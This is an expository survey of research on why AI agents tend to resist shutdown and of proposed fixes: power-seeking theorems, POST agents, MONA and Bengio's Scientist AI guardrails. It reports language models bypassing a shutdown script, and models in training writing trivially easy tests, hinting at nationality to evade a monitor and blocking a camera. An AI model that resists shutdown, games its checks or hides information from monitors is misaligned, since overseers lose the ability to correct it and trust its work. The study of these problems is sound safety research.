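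### Counting the states that could be best

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, each with a fixed reward per step. One is shutdown, and the other nine are activities it could continue forever. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutdown is best one time in ten. With 999 alternatives, it is best one time in a thousand. An agent that maximizes reward would therefore usually avoid shutdown, even without a fear of death or any hostility to people.

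Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for agents that maximize average reward in an environment with finitely many states. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. Suppose shutdown has the highest reward, 10, and another state where the agent could stay has 5. Swapping the two rewards makes the other state best. Every arrangement that favors shutdown therefore has a partner that favors something else, so at most half favor shutdown.

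The theorem covers where an agent settles, but not how it gets there. A robot might stop briefly in the middle of a room, and the theorem implies only that it usually won't stay there forever. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that does best by settling elsewhere has to avoid it completely. This kind of agent loses nothing from a temporary shutdown if its prospects are the same afterwards.

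Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a position in Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it immediately and the game ends. The other directions lead to thousands of other places where it could settle. The researchers keep the game's rules but replace its usual score with rewards assigned to the game's states. For most arrangements of the rewards, the best policy doesn't go left. Some of these agents would stay alive now only to reach a different "game over" screen later, so the result doesn't mean that most of them would play forever.

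In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the result to agents that don't maximize anything. They simplify Pac-Man to three final outcomes, which are death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, so a maximizing agent survives in the other four. An agent that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random also survives two times in three. Another of their agents has a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the setting is 1.

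These agents all have more ways to survive than to die. For agents whose choices depend on their settings, the key property is retargetability, which means that changing the settings can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Suppose that $n$ different changes each redirect an agent from shutdown to something else, and that no two of them ever produce the same settings. Then at least $n$ times as many settings avoid shutdown as choose it. An agent that walks into the ghost regardless of its settings is an exception, but nobody could direct it to do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will produce more retargetable agents, since people can direct a useful general system to many tasks.

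### Goals that fit the training

Designers don't distribute rewards at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the result still holds for the goals that remain. One of their examples is CoinRun, a game in which the agent learns to reach a coin at the end of each level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's training. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that learned the second goal runs past it.

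Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns some reward function that makes its behavior in training optimal, and that all such functions are equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or continue but can't return to any state it visited in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards in these new states, so swapping the rewards between states produces another reward function that fits the training just as well.

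In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while a state that the agent can revisit gives its reward again and again. If the agent first reaches such a state after $k$ steps and then returns every $m$ steps, the discounted number of visits is

$$V = \frac{\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma^m}$$

If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be at least $V$ times the reward of the revisited state. When $V$ is above 1, swapping the two rewards therefore makes shutdown worse than revisiting that state. The table shows $V$ for two states that are both ten steps away.

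| Discount factor | The agent can stay in the state | The agent can return every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 5.0 |

The argument works for neither state with a discount factor of 0.5, for the first state at 0.9, and for both at 0.99. If $n$ states qualify, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90% of those goals. A high discount factor kept the agent out of the trap in the work-or-indulge problem, but here it increases the number of goals that make shutdown unattractive.

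### What "most reward functions" means

The result also requires that no reward is negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model by Martin and colleagues in which shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. The best policy in that model is to shut down immediately, because any time spent in another state lowers the agent's total reward.

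This example also shows what "most" means in the first theorem. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0 and each of the nine other states where the agent could stay has a reward of −1. There are ten ways to arrange these rewards among the states, and only one favors shutdown. Most arrangements therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, but a designer can choose the one that doesn't. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every arrangement equally and that designers try to choose good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage an agent to seek power in harmful ways.

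The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each representing something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states where the agent can stay and there are nine alternatives outside, the same count makes Dreamland best 91 times in 100. Thorstad argues that if this prediction is right, designers can solve the problem by giving agents a Dreamland. If it is wrong because an agent would value all the harmless states about equally, counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent will avoid ordinary shutdown.

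Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramar. He argues that current AI systems, like people, learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. If AI systems do learn this way, some of the goals that fit the training are more likely than others. Thorstad also points out that an agent that cares about people would take an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing could do serious harm, and would change its forecast accordingly.

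The second argument works only if the agent cares about people, and those who worry about shutdown doubt that it does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position in between. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the claim predicts little because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others. According to the paper, the claim should predict more about agents that have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

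Thorstad's objections seem strong enough to show that $n/(n+1)$ should not be treated as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. But they don't show that a trained system will accept shutdown. The theorems still give designers a good reason not to expect acceptance by default, because a goal with no special provision for shutdown will usually favor some other outcome.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

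*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes that an agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's whole history up to shutdown. An agent that makes paper clips might prefer making 20 to making 10 if it shuts down at midnight either way. But it would have no preference between making 10 before a shutdown at noon and making a million before a shutdown at midnight.

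Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He gives the example of a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavor a single score can't represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, while the two kinds of mint would need different scores.

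An agent is rarely sure when it will shut down, so it chooses between actions that make different shutdown times more or less likely. For example, the paper-clip agent might be able to start work immediately or first block its off switch. Thornley argues that POST and some further conditions lead the agent to act as if it couldn't affect the probabilities of different shutdown times.

| Action | Clips if it shuts down at noon | Clips if it shuts down at midnight | Chance of a noon shutdown | Expected clips |
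|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Block the switch, then work | 9 | 19 | 1% | 18.9 |

An agent that maximizes expected clips blocks the switch. A POST agent only compares outcomes with the same shutdown time, noon with noon and midnight with midnight. Blocking the switch would leave it with one fewer clip in each case, so it starts work instead, even though it cares only about paper clips. Thornley therefore offers POST as a third line of defense, in case designers fail to make an agent do what people want and also fail to train it not to resist shutdown.

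#### Training agents to vary the length of a run

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to train such agents in nine small grid worlds. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The grid has coins worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The best choice is the 2-point coin in a short run and the 3-point coin in a long one.

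The researchers measure usefulness as the share of coin value the agent collects out of the total available in a run of the length it chose. They measure neutrality by how unpredictable that length is, using Shannon entropy. With two possible lengths, neutrality ranges from 0 bits for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 bit for an agent that chooses each half the time.

Training groups the runs into sets of 64 and pays less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In run $i$ of a set, a coin worth $c$ gives a reward of

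$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier runs in the set with the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most coin value the agent could collect in a run of that length. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9. If the first eight runs were all long, the rewards in a ninth long run are multiplied by 0.66, while those in a short run are multiplied by 1.52. Over 64 runs with the best coins each time, an agent that always presses the button earns about 19 points, while one that presses it at random half the time earns about 67.

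The agent can see its position and which coins and buttons remain, but not how many runs it has completed or how long they were. It therefore can't alternate between lengths and has to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes usefulness and neutrality.

Each agent trained for 2,048 sets, or 131,072 runs, with a discount factor of 0.95. The experiment used REINFORCE, a learning algorithm that directly adjusts action probabilities, and compared the results with those of agents trained on a more conventional reward. The new agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs, and they didn't need many more runs than the conventional agents to learn to collect coins. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues published a 2026 follow-up, again in grid worlds, in which agents trained with deep reinforcement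 learning, which uses neural networks, came close to the maximum on both measures.

These experiments show that agents can learn this pattern of choices in simple environments. They don't test whether an advanced agent would let a person turn it off. The claim that it would depends on Thornley's theoretical argument, which must show that the pattern also holds when lengths are uncertain rather than fixed.

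#### The cost of ignoring length

Thorstad objects that POST makes an agent waste good opportunities. In the main grid, always pressing the button earns 3 points per run, while pressing it half the time earns an average of 2.5. If the 3-point coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time, averaging 501 points instead of 1,000. Thorstad compares this with someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, overlooking that not paying makes jail more likely.

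Thornley and colleagues chose not to measure usefulness by the total value of the agent's coins, because rewarding that total would teach the agent to prefer longer runs, which they want to prevent. Lacking that preference could be a serious drawback for a continuing agent, because much of the value of its work may come from continuing to run. For example, if a breakdown counts as a shutdown, a POST agent may have no reason to use any resources to prevent one.

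Another objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Resistance that requires no sacrifice is a harder case. Neutrality only prevents the agent from giving something up to change when it shuts down, so designers need Thornley's further conditions to rule out this kind of resistance.

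### Aiming for a set level

Designers can also keep the full forecast but not require the agent to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for a set level of one or more quantities, called an aspiration. Many policies can usually meet an aspiration, so designers can use safety criteria to choose among them.

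For a single quantity, a simple version of the method first works backward to find the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can reach from each state. The agent then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, that can meet its target on average. After each step it updates the target so that it stays at the same relative position within the new range:

$$\text{new target} = \text{low}' + \frac{\text{target} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}}\,(\text{high}' - \text{low}')$$

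Here "low" and "high" are the limits for the chosen action, and the marked versions are the limits in the state that follows. Any amount the agent collects on the way is subtracted from the limits and the target.

Suppose a shopping agent has to bring home an average of 6 apples. The market is equally likely to have 4 or 12 left, and the agent can buy any number of them. Before it arrives, its expected purchase can be anything from 0 to 8, so the target is 75 percent of the way up the range. On arrival it buys 75 percent of the stock, which is either 3 apples or 9, for an average of 6. It could also average 6 by flipping a coin to choose between a machine that sells exactly 2 apples and a farm that sells only boxes of 10. A safety rule might exclude the farm because of the long drive.

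The example also shows a weakness of using averages. Someone who asks for 6 apples probably doesn't want 3 on some days and 9 on others. Buying all 4 when stock is low and 6 when it is high would suit them better, but would average only 5. Designers would need another rule to limit day-to-day variation.

A modest target can reduce an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone turns the agent off before it reaches the market, it can aim for 6.67 apples when it isn't shut down and still average 6 overall. If the chance of shutdown exceeds 25 percent, even buying every apple isn't enough, so the agent can meet its target only by making shutdown less likely.

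Below 25 percent, the agent can meet its target whether it blocks the switch or leaves it alone, so its choice has to depend on the safety criteria. Turner and Tadepalli's result is a warning here, because the alternatives outnumber shutdown by just as much when the agent doesn't maximize. A standing target, such as bringing home 6 apples every week, is also never finished, so it gives the agent a continuing reason to stay on, as recurring needs do for a homeostatic agent.

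### Turning off an agent with a stand-in goal

An agent that pursues a stand-in goal without looking past it can still have a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown can prevent it from reaching the goal. If the goal is to arrive somewhere once, the agent has a reason to resist only until it arrives. An agent that keeps running then needs another goal, so the period without a reason to resist may be short. If the agent gets a reward for every step it spends in the goal state, it always has a reason to resist. Turner and colleagues' theorem also covers this case. If the goal is equally likely to be any of ten states where the agent could stay, including shutdown, there is only a one in ten chance that the goal is shutdown.

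A short look-ahead helps prevent interference with shutdown more than a simple goal does. If people schedule a shutdown for an hour from now and the agent looks only ten minutes ahead, it has no reason to interfere for the first fifty minutes. An agent trained to judge single steps may have even less reason to protect its future. But if a forecast ends with a value estimate, the estimate can reflect the coming shutdown and give the agent a reason to act earlier. A short look-ahead also makes the agent more likely to walk into a trap.

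Experiments suggest that even a simple task can lead language models to resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews tests in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to turn it off. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and went on to later problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs.

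Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models explicitly that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains the resistance better than a strong drive to stay on. None of the tasks involved serious harm, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Even so, the models had only a short list of problems to finish, so long-range forecasting probably didn't cause the resistance.

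## Letting someone else judge the forecast

A forecasting agent may resist shutdown because it judges its forecasts by its own goal. A program that only made predictions would have no goal to advance by staying on, so some researchers have proposed letting someone else judge the forecasts. An overseer can judge where each of the agent's steps is likely to lead, or a predictor without goals can check the agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones.

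### Training an agent on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s_t$ that maximizes

$$r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right]$$

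where the sum covers every later reward up to the last step $T$. MONA replaces that sum with an overseer's approval:

$$r(s_t,a) + A(s_t,a)$$

The approval $A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer, who can be a person or another program, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent's later rewards do not affect how it learns to take the present step.

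The approval works like a value estimate at the end of a one-step forecast. In the work-or-indulge problem, correct approval would teach the agent to keep working, although the reward alone favors indulging. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. The agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the value of what would follow under the best policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value of what would follow under the expert's policy.

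Approval also avoids one of the dangers of rewarding a means. In the three-state problem, the agent stayed at the means when it received state values as rewards. An agent trained with MONA doesn't add up future approvals. If the same values are used as approvals, staying at the means scores $-1 + 195 = 194$ and moving to the end scores $-1 + 198 = 197$, so the agent moves to the end.

David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the aim is to make AI systems pursue only strategies that people can understand and oversee. He agreed that the method mostly addresses bad behavior that training rewards. It does much less about a model that already has bad goals for some other reason.

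### The three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that would not have worked separately. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and another for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which earned it a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers kept hidden. Under MONA, the reward for the program did not affect how the model learned to write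 tests. The model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the hidden tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality every time. After ordinary training, the model's decisions were more accurate than is possible without knowing the nationality, but the monitor found almost nothing to penalize because the model had learned to hint at the nationality. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and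 raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's accuracy dropped sharply. Under MONA, the change made no difference, and accuracy stayed at about the best level possible without the nationality.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by using a box to block the camera and then pushing in both. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to optimize over more steps to complete the task reliably, but with some settings it still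 did so without cheating.

The researchers built these environments to make cheating possible, so they don't show how often it would occur elsewhere. They also tried a series of auctions in which two agents could earn more by taking turns winning cheaply. Agents given ordinary training explored this collusion but never settled on it, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It can also prevent an agent from learning a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would have had difficulty learning that move because its overseer would not have approved of it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the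 systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

### What the approval can depend on

The method works only if the approval is independent of what the agent achieves. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen copy responded to the hints.

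Overseers could instead ask a prediction market how well an action will turn out. But traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating. The safest option is for overseers to approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this restricts the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful a step would be to the agent, without observing what the agent does next.

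In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval from a learned model. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action is part of the intended behavior and the other whether it is part of cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares his best run with results that Farquhar and colleagues published for agents with neural networks.

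| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the other two. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, and with more training this one might learn the intended behavior or start to cheat. Most of Heath's results also come from a single run per setting.

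### Approval-directed agents

This use of approval goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection". The agent needs no goal for the world as a whole. It would protect its off switch, for example, only if it expected the operator to approve.

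The agent's choice can depend on when the operator judges the action. Suppose an operator would rate honest work at 0.6 and flattery at 0.5, but flattery would raise every rating they give by 0.2. If the agent predicts how the operator would rate both actions in the same frame of mind, it chooses honest work. If the operator rates the action after the agent has taken it, flattery earns 0.7 and the agent learns to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has this incentive to manipulate the approval it receives for the current step.

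Christiano also warned that approval-directed agents might plan ahead after all. An agent has to decide what to store in memory, and if it stores whatever will be most useful later, it is choosing an action for its future results. The loan experiment is an example, because the rewritten application was the only memory the model carried into its decision. Ordinary training selected the memory that led to the best decisions, and that memory contained the hidden nationality. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge what the agent stores as well as what it does in the world.

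### Agents that ignore the future

Training an agent on one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it will reason only about that step. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways an agent that cares only about the present might still act as if it cared about the future. In the main example, the agent can press a button to gain 1 point in the current episode and lose 10 points in the next. An agent that ignores the future should press it. Researchers want to be sure that it does, because an agent that gives up a point now for a later gain might also behave well during training so that it can do something else afterwards.

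But suppose the agent reasons the same way in every episode and knows it. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it can expect $1 - 10 = -9$ points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it can expect 0. The agent may therefore refrain purely for its present reward, although its choice can't change what its predecessor did.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent past step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past step 1,000, the expected loss exceeds the 1 point it would gain. An agent that is unsure whether it is still in training could reason similarly. An agent might also care only about the present and have the goal of not pressing the button, so ignoring the future is not enough to make an agent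 safe.

These examples require an agent that reasons about its own copies or its place in a sequence. The essay contains no evidence that trained systems do this. One commenter expects current training methods to discourage cooperation between successive copies, but still considers uncertainty about time a concern.

Separating the overseer's judgment from the agent's influence also has a drawback. If an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda, an overseer who reads it may be persuaded by it and approve, while one who doesn't read it is less able to predict its effects. If overseers reject whatever they can't assess, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

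### A predictor with no goals of its own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the agent's training alone and checking its actions from outside. The paper's Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system doesn't act on the world or receive rewards for changing it. It also keeps no memory between questions, which avoids Christiano's problem with memory.

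To serve as a guardrail, the system estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one plausible meaning of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. The proposal is a research plan without experiments. Bengio and colleagues suggest first adapting existing language models as guardrails, and later training a predictor from scratch so that it doesn't pick up human goals by imitating people.

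#### One decision with three theories

The mathematics comes from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which compares the predictor to a committee whose members hold different theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, it can badly underestimate a danger that only a minority recognizes. It is much less likely to make that mistake if it always follows the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

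Suppose the heating controller proposes to skip a boiler service, and the predictor blocks any action with more than a 5 percent risk of harm. Three theories fit the data so far.

| Theory | Probability that it is right | Risk of harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wear | 80% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary wear | 15% | 2% |
| Hidden crack | 5% | 30% |

The average risk is $0.0008 + 0.003 + 0.015$, or about 1.9 percent, so a predictor that used the average would let the controller skip the service. The cautious rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. The predictor then uses the highest risk among the theories it kept. With $\alpha = 0.04$, it keeps the hidden crack, because the crack's probability of 5 percent is more than 4 percent of the total.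 The estimated risk is therefore 30 percent, and the predictor blocks the action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it drops the hidden crack but keeps ordinary wear, so the estimate is 2 percent and the predictor allows the action.

Bengio and colleagues proved that this estimate is at least as high as the true risk in every decision, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\alpha < \delta \, P(\tau^*)$$

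where $P(\tau^*)$ is the probability that the predictor gave the true theory before seeing any data. If the three boiler theories started out equally likely, $\alpha = 0.04$ gives a guarantee of almost 88 percent and $\alpha = 0.1$ gives almost 70 percent. A 99 percent guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0033. With a million equally likely theories, it would have to be below one in a hundred million. The predictor would then have to take very improbable theories seriously and would probably block most useful actions. If the true theory isn't on the list at all, the proof gives no protection.

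The guarantee covers an unlimited number of decisions, which is useful for a continuing agent. But it covers only the accuracy of the estimates, so the permitted risks still add up across decisions.

#### The exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent tried to earn as much as possible, but the machine exploded and ended the episode if a single payout was too high. The agent used each payout to learn about 1,024 possible descriptions of how the arms paid. The researchers compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

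With $\alpha$ close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment confirms that $\alpha$ controls how cautious the guardrail is, but it doesn't show that the cautious guardrail's more complicated rule is better than averaging.

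When the guardrail rejected all ten arms, the episode ended without harm. A continuing agent may not be able to stop this way. Blocking every action is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and for the car on the railway crossing it is not. Bengio and colleagues suggest handing over to a simpler, more limited AI, which would have to be able to keep the situation under control.

### Harms that take a long time

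Both approaches depend on how far ahead the judge can predict. In the work-or-indulge problem with a delay of 300 steps, the agent indulged if its value estimate was about 6 points too high. The same error in an overseer's approval would teach a MONA agent to indulge. People may foresee some dangers better than the agent, but their forecasts also become less accurate over many steps.

Overseers could learn about slow harms by seeing what earlier actions led to, and they may keep approving those harms if they never do. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show overseers simulated outcomes, so that an answer that merely sounds good gets less approval. But approval based on outcomes brought cheating back in the loan experiment, and an overseer who learns too directly from outcomes may reward a hidden trick. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on foresight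 and to use other methods against cheating within a single step. That seems reasonable when the overseer understands the domain well, but it offers little protection from harms that nobody has seen before.

The hard part of designing a guardrail is defining harm. In the four-state problem, indulging leads to Pleasure, then Last good step, then Loss. If harm means that the next state is bad, the guardrail allows the agent to indulge and to wait in Pleasure. It rejects actions only at Last good step, where every action leads to Loss. If harm means reaching Loss at any time, the risk depends on what the agent does later. Indulging has a 10 percent risk if the agent tries to recover immediately and never indulges again, but a 100 percent risk if it waits, so the predictor has to forecast the agent's behavior as well as the world's. The slot machine didn't test this, because its only harm was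 immediate.

An agent may also search for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as open. If the guardrail wrongly allows 1 harmful action in 1,000, and the agent proposes 1,000 different harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

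A predictor can affect the world even if it never acts, because people respond to its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing if customers expect it to survive, but a 99 percent chance if a trusted forecast leads them to withdraw their money. A published forecast of either 2 percent or 99 percent would be correct.

A predictor trained to be accurate after publication could choose the harmful forecast. When a forecast matches the true probability $p$, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 for the forecast of 2 percent and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99 percent. The predictor would be more accurate if it caused the bank to fail, even though nobody gave it a goal about banks.

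Bengio and colleagues propose two protections. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, so that making the world more predictable could not improve its training score. People would also ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, for example because the computer deleted it immediately. In the bank example, the only correct answer to that question is 2 percent, provided that customers would otherwise expect the bank to survive.

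If this question describes a situation that the system considers impossible, the probability of any event given that situation is undefined, so the training would not favor any particular answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system reject such questions. They also suggest using a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing a forecast would do harm, without letting that copy change the forecast.

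Guardrails have a related problem with false alarms. When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful. The guardrail can therefore keep blocking a harmless action indefinitely, unless evidence from elsewhere corrects the mistake.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The mathematical results treat harm as something that either happens or doesn't, and they don't specify who decides what counts as harm. If a heating controller must avoid endangering the family, for example, one reading of the rule might forbid any risk of a boiler fire, while a stricter one also forbids a cold bedroom. Blocking an action if any plausible reading forbids it protects against choosing the wrong reading, but it also means that one strict reading is enough to block an action. If turning the burner up risks a fire and leaving it off makes the bedroom cold, the controller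 may have no permitted action. Someone still has to choose the threshold for blocking an action and decide which readings are plausible.

The predictor also has to learn about harm from records, and an agent might tamper with those. One theory could predict when harm happens, and another when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit them equally well, so more data can't show which one the designers meant. Bengio and colleagues point out that a cautious predictor with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering as a harm, the predictor can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the theory the designers wanted.

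In MONA, the overseer's approval determines what counts as harm. This is simpler, but the loan experiment shows that a definition can easily leave something out. The monitor looked for mentions of nationality, and the model learned to convey it through tone.

### Predicting without pursuing

It might seem that an agent trained on single steps is safer because it never learns to predict distant consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that this can't be the reason if the agent is capable enough. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to $n$ subgoals in order. Suppose that the agent succeeds at every such goal with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then contain a model of its environment, whatever its training. If an action really leads to a certain state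 with probability $P$, an observer who knows only the agent's policy can work out an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an observer gives the agent a series of choices between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to commit to getting either at most 20 heads in 50 flips of an unfamiliar coin or more than 20. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. The observer can estimate the coin's bias by changing the number and seeing where the agent's choice switches. For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most 10 percentage points if $n$ is 51 and the agent is perfect, and at most 14 if $\delta$ is 0.5.

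In a simulated environment with 20 states, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that such a model can't always be recovered from the choices of an agent that is competent only at immediate goals. Its choices may show which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely either is.

An agent trained with MONA isn't necessarily this limited. If its overseer's approval teaches it to achieve many different goals over many steps, the theorem applies to it too. Farquhar and colleagues found that their models tried multi-step cheating under both MONA and ordinary training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The methods differ in whose judgment of the consequences determines what the agent learns, even if the agent can predict those consequences equally well under both.

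The Scientist AI is meant to have a model of the world but no goal. Planning requires only a model, a goal and a way to search for actions, so someone could turn an accurate predictor into an agent by adding the other two. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking it for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. They also acknowledge that feeding its answers and new observations into its next question would give it a lasting memory.

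The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or that the model covers the dangers that matter most to a continuing agent. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps and permanent shutdown. The model may also leave out rare events. If an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster and $n$ is 51, the error in the estimate of that chance can be as large as 0.6 percentage points, so even a perfect agent's choices might not reveal that the disaster is possible.
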